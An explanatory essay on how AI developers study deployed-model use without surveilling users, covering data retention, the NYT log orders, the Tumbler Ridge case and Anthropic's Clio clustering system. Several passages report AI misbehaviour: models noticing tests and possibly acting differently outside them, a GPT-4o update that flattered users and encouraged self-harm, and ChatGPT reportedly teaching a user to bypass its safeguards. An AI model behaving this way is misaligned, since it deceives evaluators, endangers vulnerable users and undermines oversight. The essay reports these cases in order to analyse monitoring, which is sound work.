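# How developers of general AI models can learn about downstream use without surveilling users

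## Who can see how a deployed model is used

The developer of a general-purpose AI model is the company that trains it and offers it to others. Many people then use the model for purposes the developer did not choose, such as drafting letters, writing software, screening job applications and summarising medical files. An organisation that uses the model in its own product or work is a deployer. The user is the person whose requests reach the model, directly or through a deployer's product.

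After a model is released, most of the evidence about its effects is in users' private conversations and deployers' computer systems. Developers need some of this evidence to tell which risks have become real, but users and deployers often have good reasons to withhold it. Several methods are meant to work with less than full access, including machine-written summaries of large groups of conversations, mathematical limits on what a published statistic can reveal, automated checks on data that stays with the customer, and reports of harm from the businesses closest to it.

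### What tests before release leave out

Tests before release can show developers, for instance, whether a model is able to write working malware, but not who will use it, for what, or inside which larger system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), compiled for NIST, the US standards agency, gives the reasons, drawn from three workshops and 87 papers. A controlled test cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and the same model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside tests.

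Some harms arise only from the combined effect of many uses. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of recruitment. If many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, an applicant whom one system wrongly marks down may be rejected by every employer that uses it. Testing a single system would not reveal this harm, because it depends on how many employers use the system.

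Developers also miss more ordinary faults before release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that OpenAI could do this only because it ran the model itself.

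### From the doctor to the developer

Suppose a company sells medical-records software to clinics. When a doctor asks for a one-page summary of a patient's file, the software sends the notes and the company's own instructions to a general-purpose model, which returns the summary. The summaries occasionally leave out a drug allergy.

The doctor sees the request, the answer and, later, the patient. The company can see who asked, which notes its software fetched, what came back and whether the doctor corrected it. It also receives any complaints from clinics. Deployers still miss some use. Participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations often do not know who is using which AI systems, especially on personal devices. If a doctor pastes the notes into a chatbot on a private account, the company has no record of the exchange, and the chatbot's developer receives it as an ordinary consumer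 conversation.

The next party is the host, the business that runs the model. It receives the whole bundle because the model has to process it. The host also knows which customer sent the request and when, but not which doctor asked, unless the company passes that on.

The developer often hosts the model itself, perhaps on servers rented from a cloud provider. But a cloud provider may also run the model and sell access to it, in which case the developer may not see how the model is used. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs the models on its Bedrock service in its own accounts and gives the models' developers no access to those accounts. Microsoft likewise states that prompts and outputs from the OpenAI models it sells are not available to OpenAI.

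Cloud providers monitor use themselves, relying on classifiers, which are automated models that sort a conversation into a category such as suspected fraud. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some business customers, and may have people review what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS's *Data retention* describes human review as the model provider's condition for access to the two Claude models, although the provider never receives the content.

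Google's arrangement is less clear. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that customers must share their Claude Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the retained data is held in the cloud provider's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools ran on the logs inside Google's cloud, but neither document specifies whether they do. Anthropic also sells versions of its service through AWS and Google Cloud in which it handles the data itself, on the same terms as its own API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model). Customers therefore need to look at the contract, not just the name of the cloud, to learn who can see their prompts.

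### Reading, keeping and zero data retention

Retention means storing prompts and outputs after the model has answered, which developers do partly to catch abuse. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a need to prevent harm requires it. These logs may contain prompts and responses, along with labels that classifiers have attached to them. Investigators can use the logs to review earlier requests, since a request that looked harmless alone may look different alongside others from the same account.

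Zero data retention (ZDR) is an agreement that the developer will not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. The text still passes through the developer's machines, where a classifier can scan it, but the developer cannot review it later.

The medical-records company has such an agreement and buys directly from the developer. It may not have needed the agreement. Anthropic, for example, offers health businesses a separate arrangement for data under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, which allows storage with encryption and access controls, and tells them they don't need ZDR as well. But suppose the clinics insisted that no outsider store their patients' notes. The developer then knows the company's account and how heavily it uses the model, but has no stored summaries to check for the missing allergies.

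Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the customer's agreement. OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR for a particular model and customer, with written notice, where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. For its most capable models, it requires 30-day retention and does not normally offer its original form of ZDR. The retention requirement was the subject of a dispute with business customers in 2026. Under an earlier version of its ZDR terms, Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers after the classified text was gone.

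It helps to separate four kinds of evidence about how a model is used. Content is the words and images. Metadata is the circumstances of use, such as the account, the time and the volume. Classifier outputs are the labels that classifiers assign. Outcomes are what happened in the world afterwards. The table shows what the developer can see of each as of December 2026.

| Route to the model | Content | Metadata | Classifier outputs | Outcomes |
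|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's consumer app | Yes, stored under the consumer terms | The user's account and activity | Yes | What users mention or report |
| Developer's API | Yes; OpenAI stores it for up to 30 days by default | The deployer's account; its users only if the deployer identifies them | Yes | What the deployer reports |
| Resale through a cloud | Not on Bedrock or from Microsoft; Google Cloud requires sharing for some Claude models | Depends on the contract with the cloud provider | Mostly with the cloud provider | What the deployer or cloud provider reports |
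| API under ZDR | During processing only, apart from the exceptions | The deployer's account and volume of use | May remain after the content has gone | What the deployer reports |
| Model on the user's own device | Only if the app sends it back | Only if the app sends it back | Only if the app sends them back | What users or the press report |
| Downloadable weights | No | Download counts, sometimes contact details | No | Public reports, and outputs that turn up in circulation |

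### The blind spot of downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets people use the models without sending requests through the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can centrally monitor such a model or reliably recall it. Their example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from a single site. A developer can publish safety filters alongside the weights, but users can easily switch them off.

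Many businesses run open-weight models on rented cloud servers. Stein and colleagues note that the host then receives the usage data, even though the developer does not. Usage is almost completely hidden when people run the model on their own hardware, because the hosts are then small and scattered. The same is largely true of a model on a phone or laptop, unless its maker has built the app to send usage data back.

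Once people can download a model, its developer has only indirect signals of how they use it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which deals with sexual images made without consent and sexual images of children, lists these signals as where people host the model, who downloads it, how they modify and redistribute it, and what its outputs look like once shared. A developer can require contact details before a download, but this records only who obtained the model, not what they did with it. Hidden marks in the output would help to trace it, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that users can remove them.

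A partial remedy is staged release, which Casper and colleagues discuss. The developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and only then decides whether to publish the weights. This lets the developer observe early users, but later users may not resemble them. Tse and colleagues say that providers of closed models can monitor use, but that even their view of what happens downstream "remains narrow".

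### What a complete log would still not show

If the medical-records company gave up its zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement and the developer stored and read everything, the developer would find a set of notes, a summary that left out the allergy, and perhaps a "thanks" from the doctor. A careful reader could spot the omission. But the developer would need the clinic's files to learn whether the doctor also noticed it, whether the doctor prescribed the drug, and whether the patient was harmed.

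Stein and colleagues distinguish usage information from information about impacts and incidents, which comes from incident reports, surveys of the people affected, and economic statistics. They want governments to connect the two, much as the US drug regulator links population-wide data on a medicine to the observations of individual doctors. The obstacles are partly legal. Rao and colleagues write that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that promises of privacy to business customers may also prevent sharing.

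Researchers who study conversations run into this limit even when they are not looking for harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know how much time coding agents save. Conversation records show how long a task took with the model's help, but not how long it would have taken without it. METR had Claude, Anthropic's model, estimate the missing figure, and compared its estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the two correlated, but METR needed data from outside the logs to check this. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a way to detect risk factors for psychological harm in a model's replies, and similarly warns that detecting them is not evidence that any particular user was harmed.

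### Three reasons to look

How much a developer needs to see depends on what it wants to find out, and three aims are easy to run together.

One reason to study use is to understand it in general: what people ask for, in what proportions, and how that changes. A sample is enough for this, and nobody has to read it. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups, including METR, study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May through a tool that showed them only categories and percentages. A Stanford team found that people were delegating consequential tasks in over half of the conversations it studied. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, examines what people ask of the image generator Nano Banana. The researchers could not view individual images or conversations, so they worked from summaries of grouped text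 prompts.

Detecting a known kind of misuse requires more: a classifier to check each request, a link from the request to an account the developer can suspend, and preferably enough stored text to tell whether the classifier was right. Customers without retention don't let Microsoft store that text, but Microsoft can still run automated review on their traffic as it passes. If that review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept storage and human review.

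The third aim, discovering new misuse, is the hardest because no category for it exists yet. Someone has to notice that unflagged conversations resemble one another, then learn enough about them to understand why. Aggregated data can help. In Anthropic's pilot, some categories turned out to describe violations of the company's rules, although the researchers had set out to study other things, and the company passed the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. But this works only when the misuse is common enough to form a category.

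A second invented case is a fraud ring with ten accounts on a chatbot service that handles 200 million conversations a week. The ring has 400 of those conversations, about 40 per account, or two in every million on the service. In each one, it requests a polite letter telling a tenant that the landlord's bank details have changed. Property managers write such letters every day, and there is no classifier for this scheme yet. A random sample of 250,000 conversations would contain, on average, half a conversation from the ring, and about 61% of such samples would contain none. Even reading all 400 would not prove fraud, because the proof is a rent payment into the wrong account, and the tenant's bank will know about that long before the developer does.

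## What separates monitoring from surveillance

To stop the fraud ring, the developer would have to trace the letters to ten accounts, have someone read a few of the letters, and close the accounts. It could learn, without doing any of this, that people often want help with letters to tenants. Developers tend to call both activities monitoring, and their critics tend to call both surveillance.

In *Surveillance Studies* (2007), the sociologist David Lyon defined surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes such as influence, management or protection. By this definition, surveillance is directed at particular people by someone who intends to affect them. It can be well meant, since protection is one of the purposes.

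### Six questions

| Question | Closer to monitoring | Closer to surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person identifiable? | Nobody can trace the finding to an account or a name | The finding comes with an account, a name or enough detail to work one out |
| Does a human read the content? | Only software processes it | Staff or contractors read it |
| How long does the developer keep it? | Until the model has answered | For years, or with no end date |
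| For what purpose? | To learn how people use the model | To find particular users |
| Can it lead to action against the person? | It can only change the product | It can lead to a ban or a call to the police |
| Did the person know and agree? | The person chose to take part | The person found out later, or never |

Identifiability and action matter most. As a working definition, monitoring becomes surveillance when the developer can tie what it learns to a particular person and act against that person because of it. The other four answers affect how intrusive the surveillance is and how easily the developer can justify it.

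The developer is monitoring if it counts how many of the medical-records company's requests ask for a summary of a patient's file, even though the counting software has to process every request. It is surveilling if its classifier marks one clinic's account as possible prescription fraud, even if the label is right and nobody has read the notes. "Surveillance" is a neutral term here, and it also covers scanning uploads for child sexual abuse material, which few people want developers to stop.

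Some cases don't fit the definition neatly. An employee who reads a stranger's chats out of curiosity invades that person's privacy, but the snooping isn't systematic. A single tool can also start with text linked to accounts and end with only a percentage, so it makes sense to ask the questions at each stage.

### Norms and purposes

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy is "contextual integrity" rather than secrecy or control. Information should flow by the norms of the setting in which people shared it, which is why the same fact can be harmless in one place and damaging in another. A description of a flow specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence. A change in any of these can break the norm.

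A patient tells a doctor about an allergy in confidence. The clinic's software sends the note to a model, and most patients would probably accept this as part of their care, much as they accept a laboratory's involvement. If the developer passed the note to an insurer, the recipient and the terms would both change, and this flow of information would break existing norms even though the patient disclosed the allergy freely. Nissenbaum treats a new flow that breaks existing norms as suspect at first, but accepts that it may be justified if it serves the aims of the setting better than the old practice did. Reading a few summaries to find out why allergies are missing from them might pass that test.

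Chatbots are a hard case because they have few settled norms. The same person may use one as a search engine in the morning and as a therapist at night. Borrowing the norms of therapy would not settle much, because even therapists make exceptions to confidentiality. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. Relying on norms could also be circular, since a company that scans conversations for long enough may make scanning the norm.

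Data protection law has a related principle called purpose limitation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, a company considers how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. The regulation treats statistics as a compatible purpose if safeguards are in place. Its preamble adds that nobody should use the results to support decisions about a particular person, which is close to the distinction drawn above.

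The law makes it easier for a developer to count what users do than to build files on them. When a developer handles a deployer's data, it must also ask whose purpose it is serving. A developer that processes clinic notes on the deployer's instructions takes on its own legal responsibility once it uses the notes for its own purposes. The weakness of purpose limitation is that companies write the purposes themselves and can use broad phrases like "to keep our services safe".

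### When only software reads

Classifiers scan far more conversations than any staff could read. People have long disputed whether this counts as surveillance when no person sees the text. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, argued in the Washington Post in 2005 that it does not. He reasoned that a computer's sifting invades nobody's privacy because a computer is not sentient, and that the sifting keeps most private material away from human readers.

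The argument is stronger when the software can report only one thing. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a police dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only the presence of something nobody has a right to possess. A classifier that reported only serious crimes and discarded everything else would be a fair equivalent.

I doubt that most classifiers are like the dog. A dog recognises a few smells, but a developer can search the same text for political opinions just by giving a language model a new instruction. Posner's premise is also questionable, because a scan that nobody reads can still hurt someone if it automatically closes an account that person needs for work.

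The comparison also needs a very accurate detector. Suppose 200 of the 200 million weekly conversations on the chatbot service involve a real plan for violence, and a classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 198 real plans and about 200,000 innocent conversations. The developer would have to let people read the innocent conversations or let software punish the users who had them.

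The case for calling monitoring surveillance rests on the power it gives developers over users. In the panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham, inmates behave because a guard might be watching, even when the tower is empty. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Users who expect software to report them may similarly avoid asking about an illness or a violent partner. The European Court of Human Rights held in *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) that storing data about someone's private life interferes with it, whether or not anyone later uses the data.

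The ability to look at users' data is not enough to make a system surveillance, because every spam filter and every server that hosts a model would then qualify. The Wikipedia readers in Penney's study were also reacting to a government, which, unlike a model developer, can imprison them. And some deterrence is welcome, since a fraud ring should worry about being detected.

A better test of surveillance is what happens after a classifier flags a user's text. If the classifier makes the model decline the request and leaves no record, nobody has learned anything about the user. If it attaches a label to the account, that label can remain after the text is deleted and lead to a suspension, so labelling accounts is surveillance even before anyone reviews them.

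### Logs that a court can demand

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep the output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions. Customers who used ZDR were also unaffected, because OpenAI had none of their data to keep.

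In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected that a court order overrode its users' choices about data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein was not persuaded and suggested that the user agreement already allowed OpenAI to retain data for a legal process, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under a change the parties negotiated and the court approved in October. As Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) explains, OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. OpenAI describes this as limited data from April to September 2025, stored separately for a small legal and security team. It also says it no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland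 or the UK.

The publishers also wanted to read a different set of logs, conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They first sought 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to hand over only the ones among these that matched search terms. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

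Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied the judges: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the text. Stein also distinguished the logs from secret wiretaps, because users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*).

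Removing the identifying details was difficult. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions against OpenAI, says that the company first produced the sample with over 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and that Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. Details left in a text can sometimes reveal who wrote it, so the more useful version probably also carried a greater risk of identifying users.

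In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The sanctions motion, filed in July, alleges that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the preservation order. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says it complied with the earlier order to produce 20 million logs.

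By the working definition, the forced storage was not surveillance, because OpenAI could use the extra data only to meet its legal obligations and not to act against users. But how long the data was kept, and why, changed in a day against OpenAI's wishes. A developer can keep a promise to delete logs only unless a court orders otherwise, so the only sure way to protect logs is not to collect them. The law lecturer Ryan Kriger made a similar point in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data to begin with.

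Deleting logs has drawbacks, however, and not only for users. Logs are also evidence about the developer's own conduct, which is why the publishers wanted them. A company that argues for its users' privacy in such a case is also arguing for its own interests.

In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (November 2025), OpenAI announced plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as plans to harm others, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

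### The account OpenAI had already banned

Three months later, a shooting created pressure in the opposite direction. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school. She then killed herself.

OpenAI told Canada's minister for AI in a letter that its automated system had detected her ChatGPT account and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether she had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer her to the police because it did not see "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to the Canadian government, says that employees had debated whether to refer the case.

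The minister, Evan Solomon, said that any company that can alert the police should do so, Carrier Management (2026) reported. OpenAI answered that it had already made its threshold more flexible "several months ago", according to Global News. OpenAI also said that it would refer the same account if it discovered it today, and promised direct contacts with Canadian police, according to The Logic.

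On that timeline, OpenAI relaxed the threshold after the ban but before the shooting. A looser threshold affects a closed case only if someone reviews the case again, which requires the developer to have kept the conversations.

Several lawsuits followed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police. British Columbia sued on 21 September 2026. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

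That month an American journalist also published some of the shooter's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist learned ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

OpenAI's handling of the account was surveillance under the working definition because the company identified a user, had people review her account, and acted against her. Yet the complaint was that OpenAI had done too little. The definition doesn't settle whether the company should have called the police.

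The argument for calling the police is that a wrong referral usually leads to an unpleasant visit, while a missed one may lead to deaths. The argument against is that the reviewers saw text rather than a person, and that the account stands out only in hindsight from those of everyone else who wrote about violence. A low threshold would send police to novelists and to people in mental distress, for whom such a visit can itself be dangerous. A developer also differs from a therapist, who hears a threat from a patient, because the developer searches everyone's conversations to find one.

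BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts urged caution about new laws, but CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that OpenAI's voluntary promises show why enforceable duties are necessary. I think a public threshold for reporting users would be better than a private one, because outsiders could examine it. But a law that punished companies only for what they knew would give them a reason not to look. A developer that had only counted violent conversations would have had no one to report, and so could not have prevented any harm.

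### Consent, and the people it leaves out

Consent seems to avoid these problems when people knowingly hand over their conversations, because they then have little reason to feel watched. Accepting the terms of service is a much weaker form of consent. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 53.8% did not know that their chats could be used to improve models, and 76.5% were not sure whether they could opt out.

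These answers date from June and July 2024, and the survey did not ask about monitoring, so they are only indirect evidence of what users expect. But if most regular users did not know about training, it seems unlikely that many had thought about classifiers, human reviewers or court orders. In a proposed class action from September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside firms reviewed conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The lawsuit may also suggest that users do not expect such review, but a case brought by two people cannot show what most users think.

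Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A doctor can agree to share a chat history, but can't consent for the patients mentioned in it. If the doctor uses the model through a deployer's product, the deployer may have signed the contract without asking the doctor.

Researchers can get people's consent to study their conversations in several ways, including offering free access to a model or paying them. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected a million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT, through a website the researchers ran, if they agreed to share their chats. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), Wang, Bilal and Zaman used histories from 2,626 people in the US who had opted in through Measure Protocol, a data company that paid them for their ChatGPT or Gemini records.

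Even when users consent, people may read their conversations. Wang and colleagues had two team members label each of 4,000 sampled conversations by hand to train a classifier to find those about money or health. The team received the text without direct identifiers and published only aggregate results.

Interviews can reveal things that logs don't contain, such as why a user asked a question and what happened next. In Anthropic Interviewer, Claude conducts the interviews, so the company can question many users at once. Anthropic stores the answers for up to five years and separates them from the user's ID when its research staff read them. It offers the tool to people with consumer accounts, so it misses those who use Claude through a deployer's product. The Trust and Safety team may review interviews flagged for breaking the usage policy, which is understandable but gives anyone who misuses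 Claude a good reason not to mention the misuse in an interview.

People who volunteer are likely to differ from those who don't, who may have something to hide. Anonymity reduces this problem a little. Over a quarter of the regular users in Grosse and Ebert's study admitted trying to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give. Their reasons were curiosity about its limits, entertainment and wanting specific information, each cited about equally often. Zhao and colleagues also found many toxic conversations, and suspected that the lack of registration had attracted people who wanted to write them.

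Criminals have much more to lose by volunteering for a panel than people testing a chatbot's limits do. Even if they volunteered as readily as everyone else, there would be too few of them for a panel to find reliably. If a chatbot service had 20 million users and a fraud ring held ten of the accounts, a random panel of 2,626 users would include one of those ten about once in 760 attempts.

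## Summarising and counting conversations that no person reads

A panel includes only the people who agreed to join it. Everyone else's conversations are already on the developer's servers, and the developer can have a language model process them so that staff see only the totals.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built for this purpose. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations", and Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Clio turns a sample of conversations into a list of the things people were doing, each with a short description and a percentage. Nobody writes the list beforehand, so in principle it can include uses that nobody at Anthropic had thought of.

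### Eight conversations, step by step

Real runs cover hundreds of thousands of conversations, but eight are enough to show how the system works. Suppose each comes from a different account. Four people want letters written to tenants, three want a prescription explained, and one, who has a rare lung disease, wants to know whether the mould in a rented flat is making it worse.

An analyst first writes questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Software can answer some of them, such as how many messages a conversation has, by counting. Claude processes each conversation and writes answers to the rest. The most useful question is often what the user wanted. Claude's instructions are to use at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns.

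One of the eight conversations begins, "I'm Dana Whitlock and I manage Alder Court. Please tell Mr Osei in flat 4 that his rent goes to a new account from March." Claude might answer that the user asked for a letter telling a tenant that the landlord's bank details have changed. That answer omits the names and any hint of whether the writer is a property manager or a fraudster.

An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio's vectors had 768 numbers each, but this example uses two. The tenant letters are at (8, 1), (8, 2), (9, 1) and (9, 2), the prescriptions are at (1, 8), (2, 9) and (3, 10), and the mould question, which concerns both housing and illness, is at (6, 6).

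A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into k groups, where the analyst chooses k. It places k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

S = the sum, over all vectors, of (distance from the vector to the centre of its group)²

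With k = 3, the best grouping puts the mould question in a group of its own, and S is 6. With k = 2, the question has to join one of the other groups, and which one depends on where the centres started. S is 24.75 if it joins the prescriptions and 27.2 if it joins the letters. The algorithm can still stop at the worse result, because the mould question is then closer to the centre of the letters (4.1 away) than to the centre of the prescriptions (5 away).

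Borderline cases like this are probably common, since Tamkin and colleagues found that types of conversation don't have sharp boundaries. They don't publish their values of k. Knowing those values could help abusers work out how much they can do before their conversations show up as a separate group.

Clio next discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts separately so that one very active user cannot form a group alone. If the minimum group size were three, Clio would discard the mould question if it were in a group by itself. The rule is meant to remove such small groups because a person with a rare disease, for example, may be easy to recognise. But it would also remove the first two reports of a new danger.

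For each remaining group, Claude then writes a cluster summary, a short description of what the group's conversations have in common. It works from 50 answers in the group and the 50 nearest answers outside it, which helps it describe what is distinctive about the group. In this example, it might write the title "Write letters to residential tenants" and a two-sentence explanation.

Another prompt has Claude rate each cluster summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means the summary contains nothing specific, a 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community. If the title had been "Write letters to the tenants of Alder Court", it should have scored 2 or lower, and Clio would have removed the cluster.

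A real run produces thousands of clusters, too many to look through, so Claude proposes broader categories and assigns each cluster to one of them. It then renames the categories to fit what ended up inside. The tenant letters might go under "Draft business correspondence", and that under "Help with writing". The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor at every level:

factor = (clusters at the top ÷ clusters at the bottom)^(1 ÷ (levels − 1))

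With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the number of clusters shrinks by a factor of 0.01 to the power of one half, or a tenth, at each step up, so the middle level has about 100.

The analyst sees that half of the conversations were requests for letters to tenants, and can break those requests down by the answers to the other questions, such as which language was used. The conversations stay in a restricted environment that only a few authorised staff can enter. When investigating abuse, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes and can trace the results to accounts, so that use of Clio is surveillance.

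All this was cheap even in 2024, when Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for answering the questions. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) describes a newer system that samples conversations every day, so the company can track usage by the day or even the hour.

### The original tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on models that Anthropic has long since replaced, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. They first checked its stages one at a time, which required a few people to read some users' conversations to show that nobody had to read the rest. Reviewers compared 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools, with Claude's summaries of them. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones were of long conversations that covered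 several topics, some of which the summary left out. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

To test the whole pipeline on conversations with known topics, the team had Claude write 19,476 of them, spread over 20 topics and 15 languages. Clio placed 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set of 19,488 conversations, about unethical or dangerous subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to overlapping categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material.

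The 94% figure probably overstates how well Clio sorts real conversations. Each invented conversation started from a single topic, whereas real conversations drift between topics. The team also gave Clio the 20 correct categories and tested only whether it sorted the conversations into them. When Clio generated its own categories, most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst looking for political uses would have had little reason to open that category.

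For the privacy test, Claude applied the five-point scale to material from 5,000 real conversations. It found private details, meaning a score of 1 or 2, in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. The team had tested this automated rater on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it was right 98% of the time. The 1.5% figure is rough because it is smaller than the rater's 2% error rate. The zero for cluster summaries is more convincing because almost all of them received the top score.

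Still, Claude both wrote and graded the summaries, so it could miss the same detail both times. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and say that free text makes it hard to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Determined outsiders can test the summaries more rigorously than another copy of Claude, and in 2026 Anthropic had researchers at Imperial College London try to identify users from published summaries.

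In a million conversations from October 2024, Clio found that building websites and apps was the largest category, at over 10%. It also found clusters that few people would have listed in advance, such as interpreting dreams, managing traffic flow, and having Claude run a fantasy role-playing game.

### Counting by fixed categories

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues took the opposite approach, writing the categories first and then counting the messages in each. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. One language model removed identifying details, and another assigned each message to one of 24 types of request, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. The second model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more"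 can't be classified alone. None of the researchers saw any messages, and their software hid the text to prevent accidental viewing.

Under this scheme the letter to Mr Osei would probably count as "personal writing or communication", along with birthday greetings, and the analyst would never learn that letters to tenants were a distinct use. But the category means the same thing from one month to the next, so Chatterji and colleagues could show that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. That comparison would be much harder with clusters, because their boundaries change with every run.

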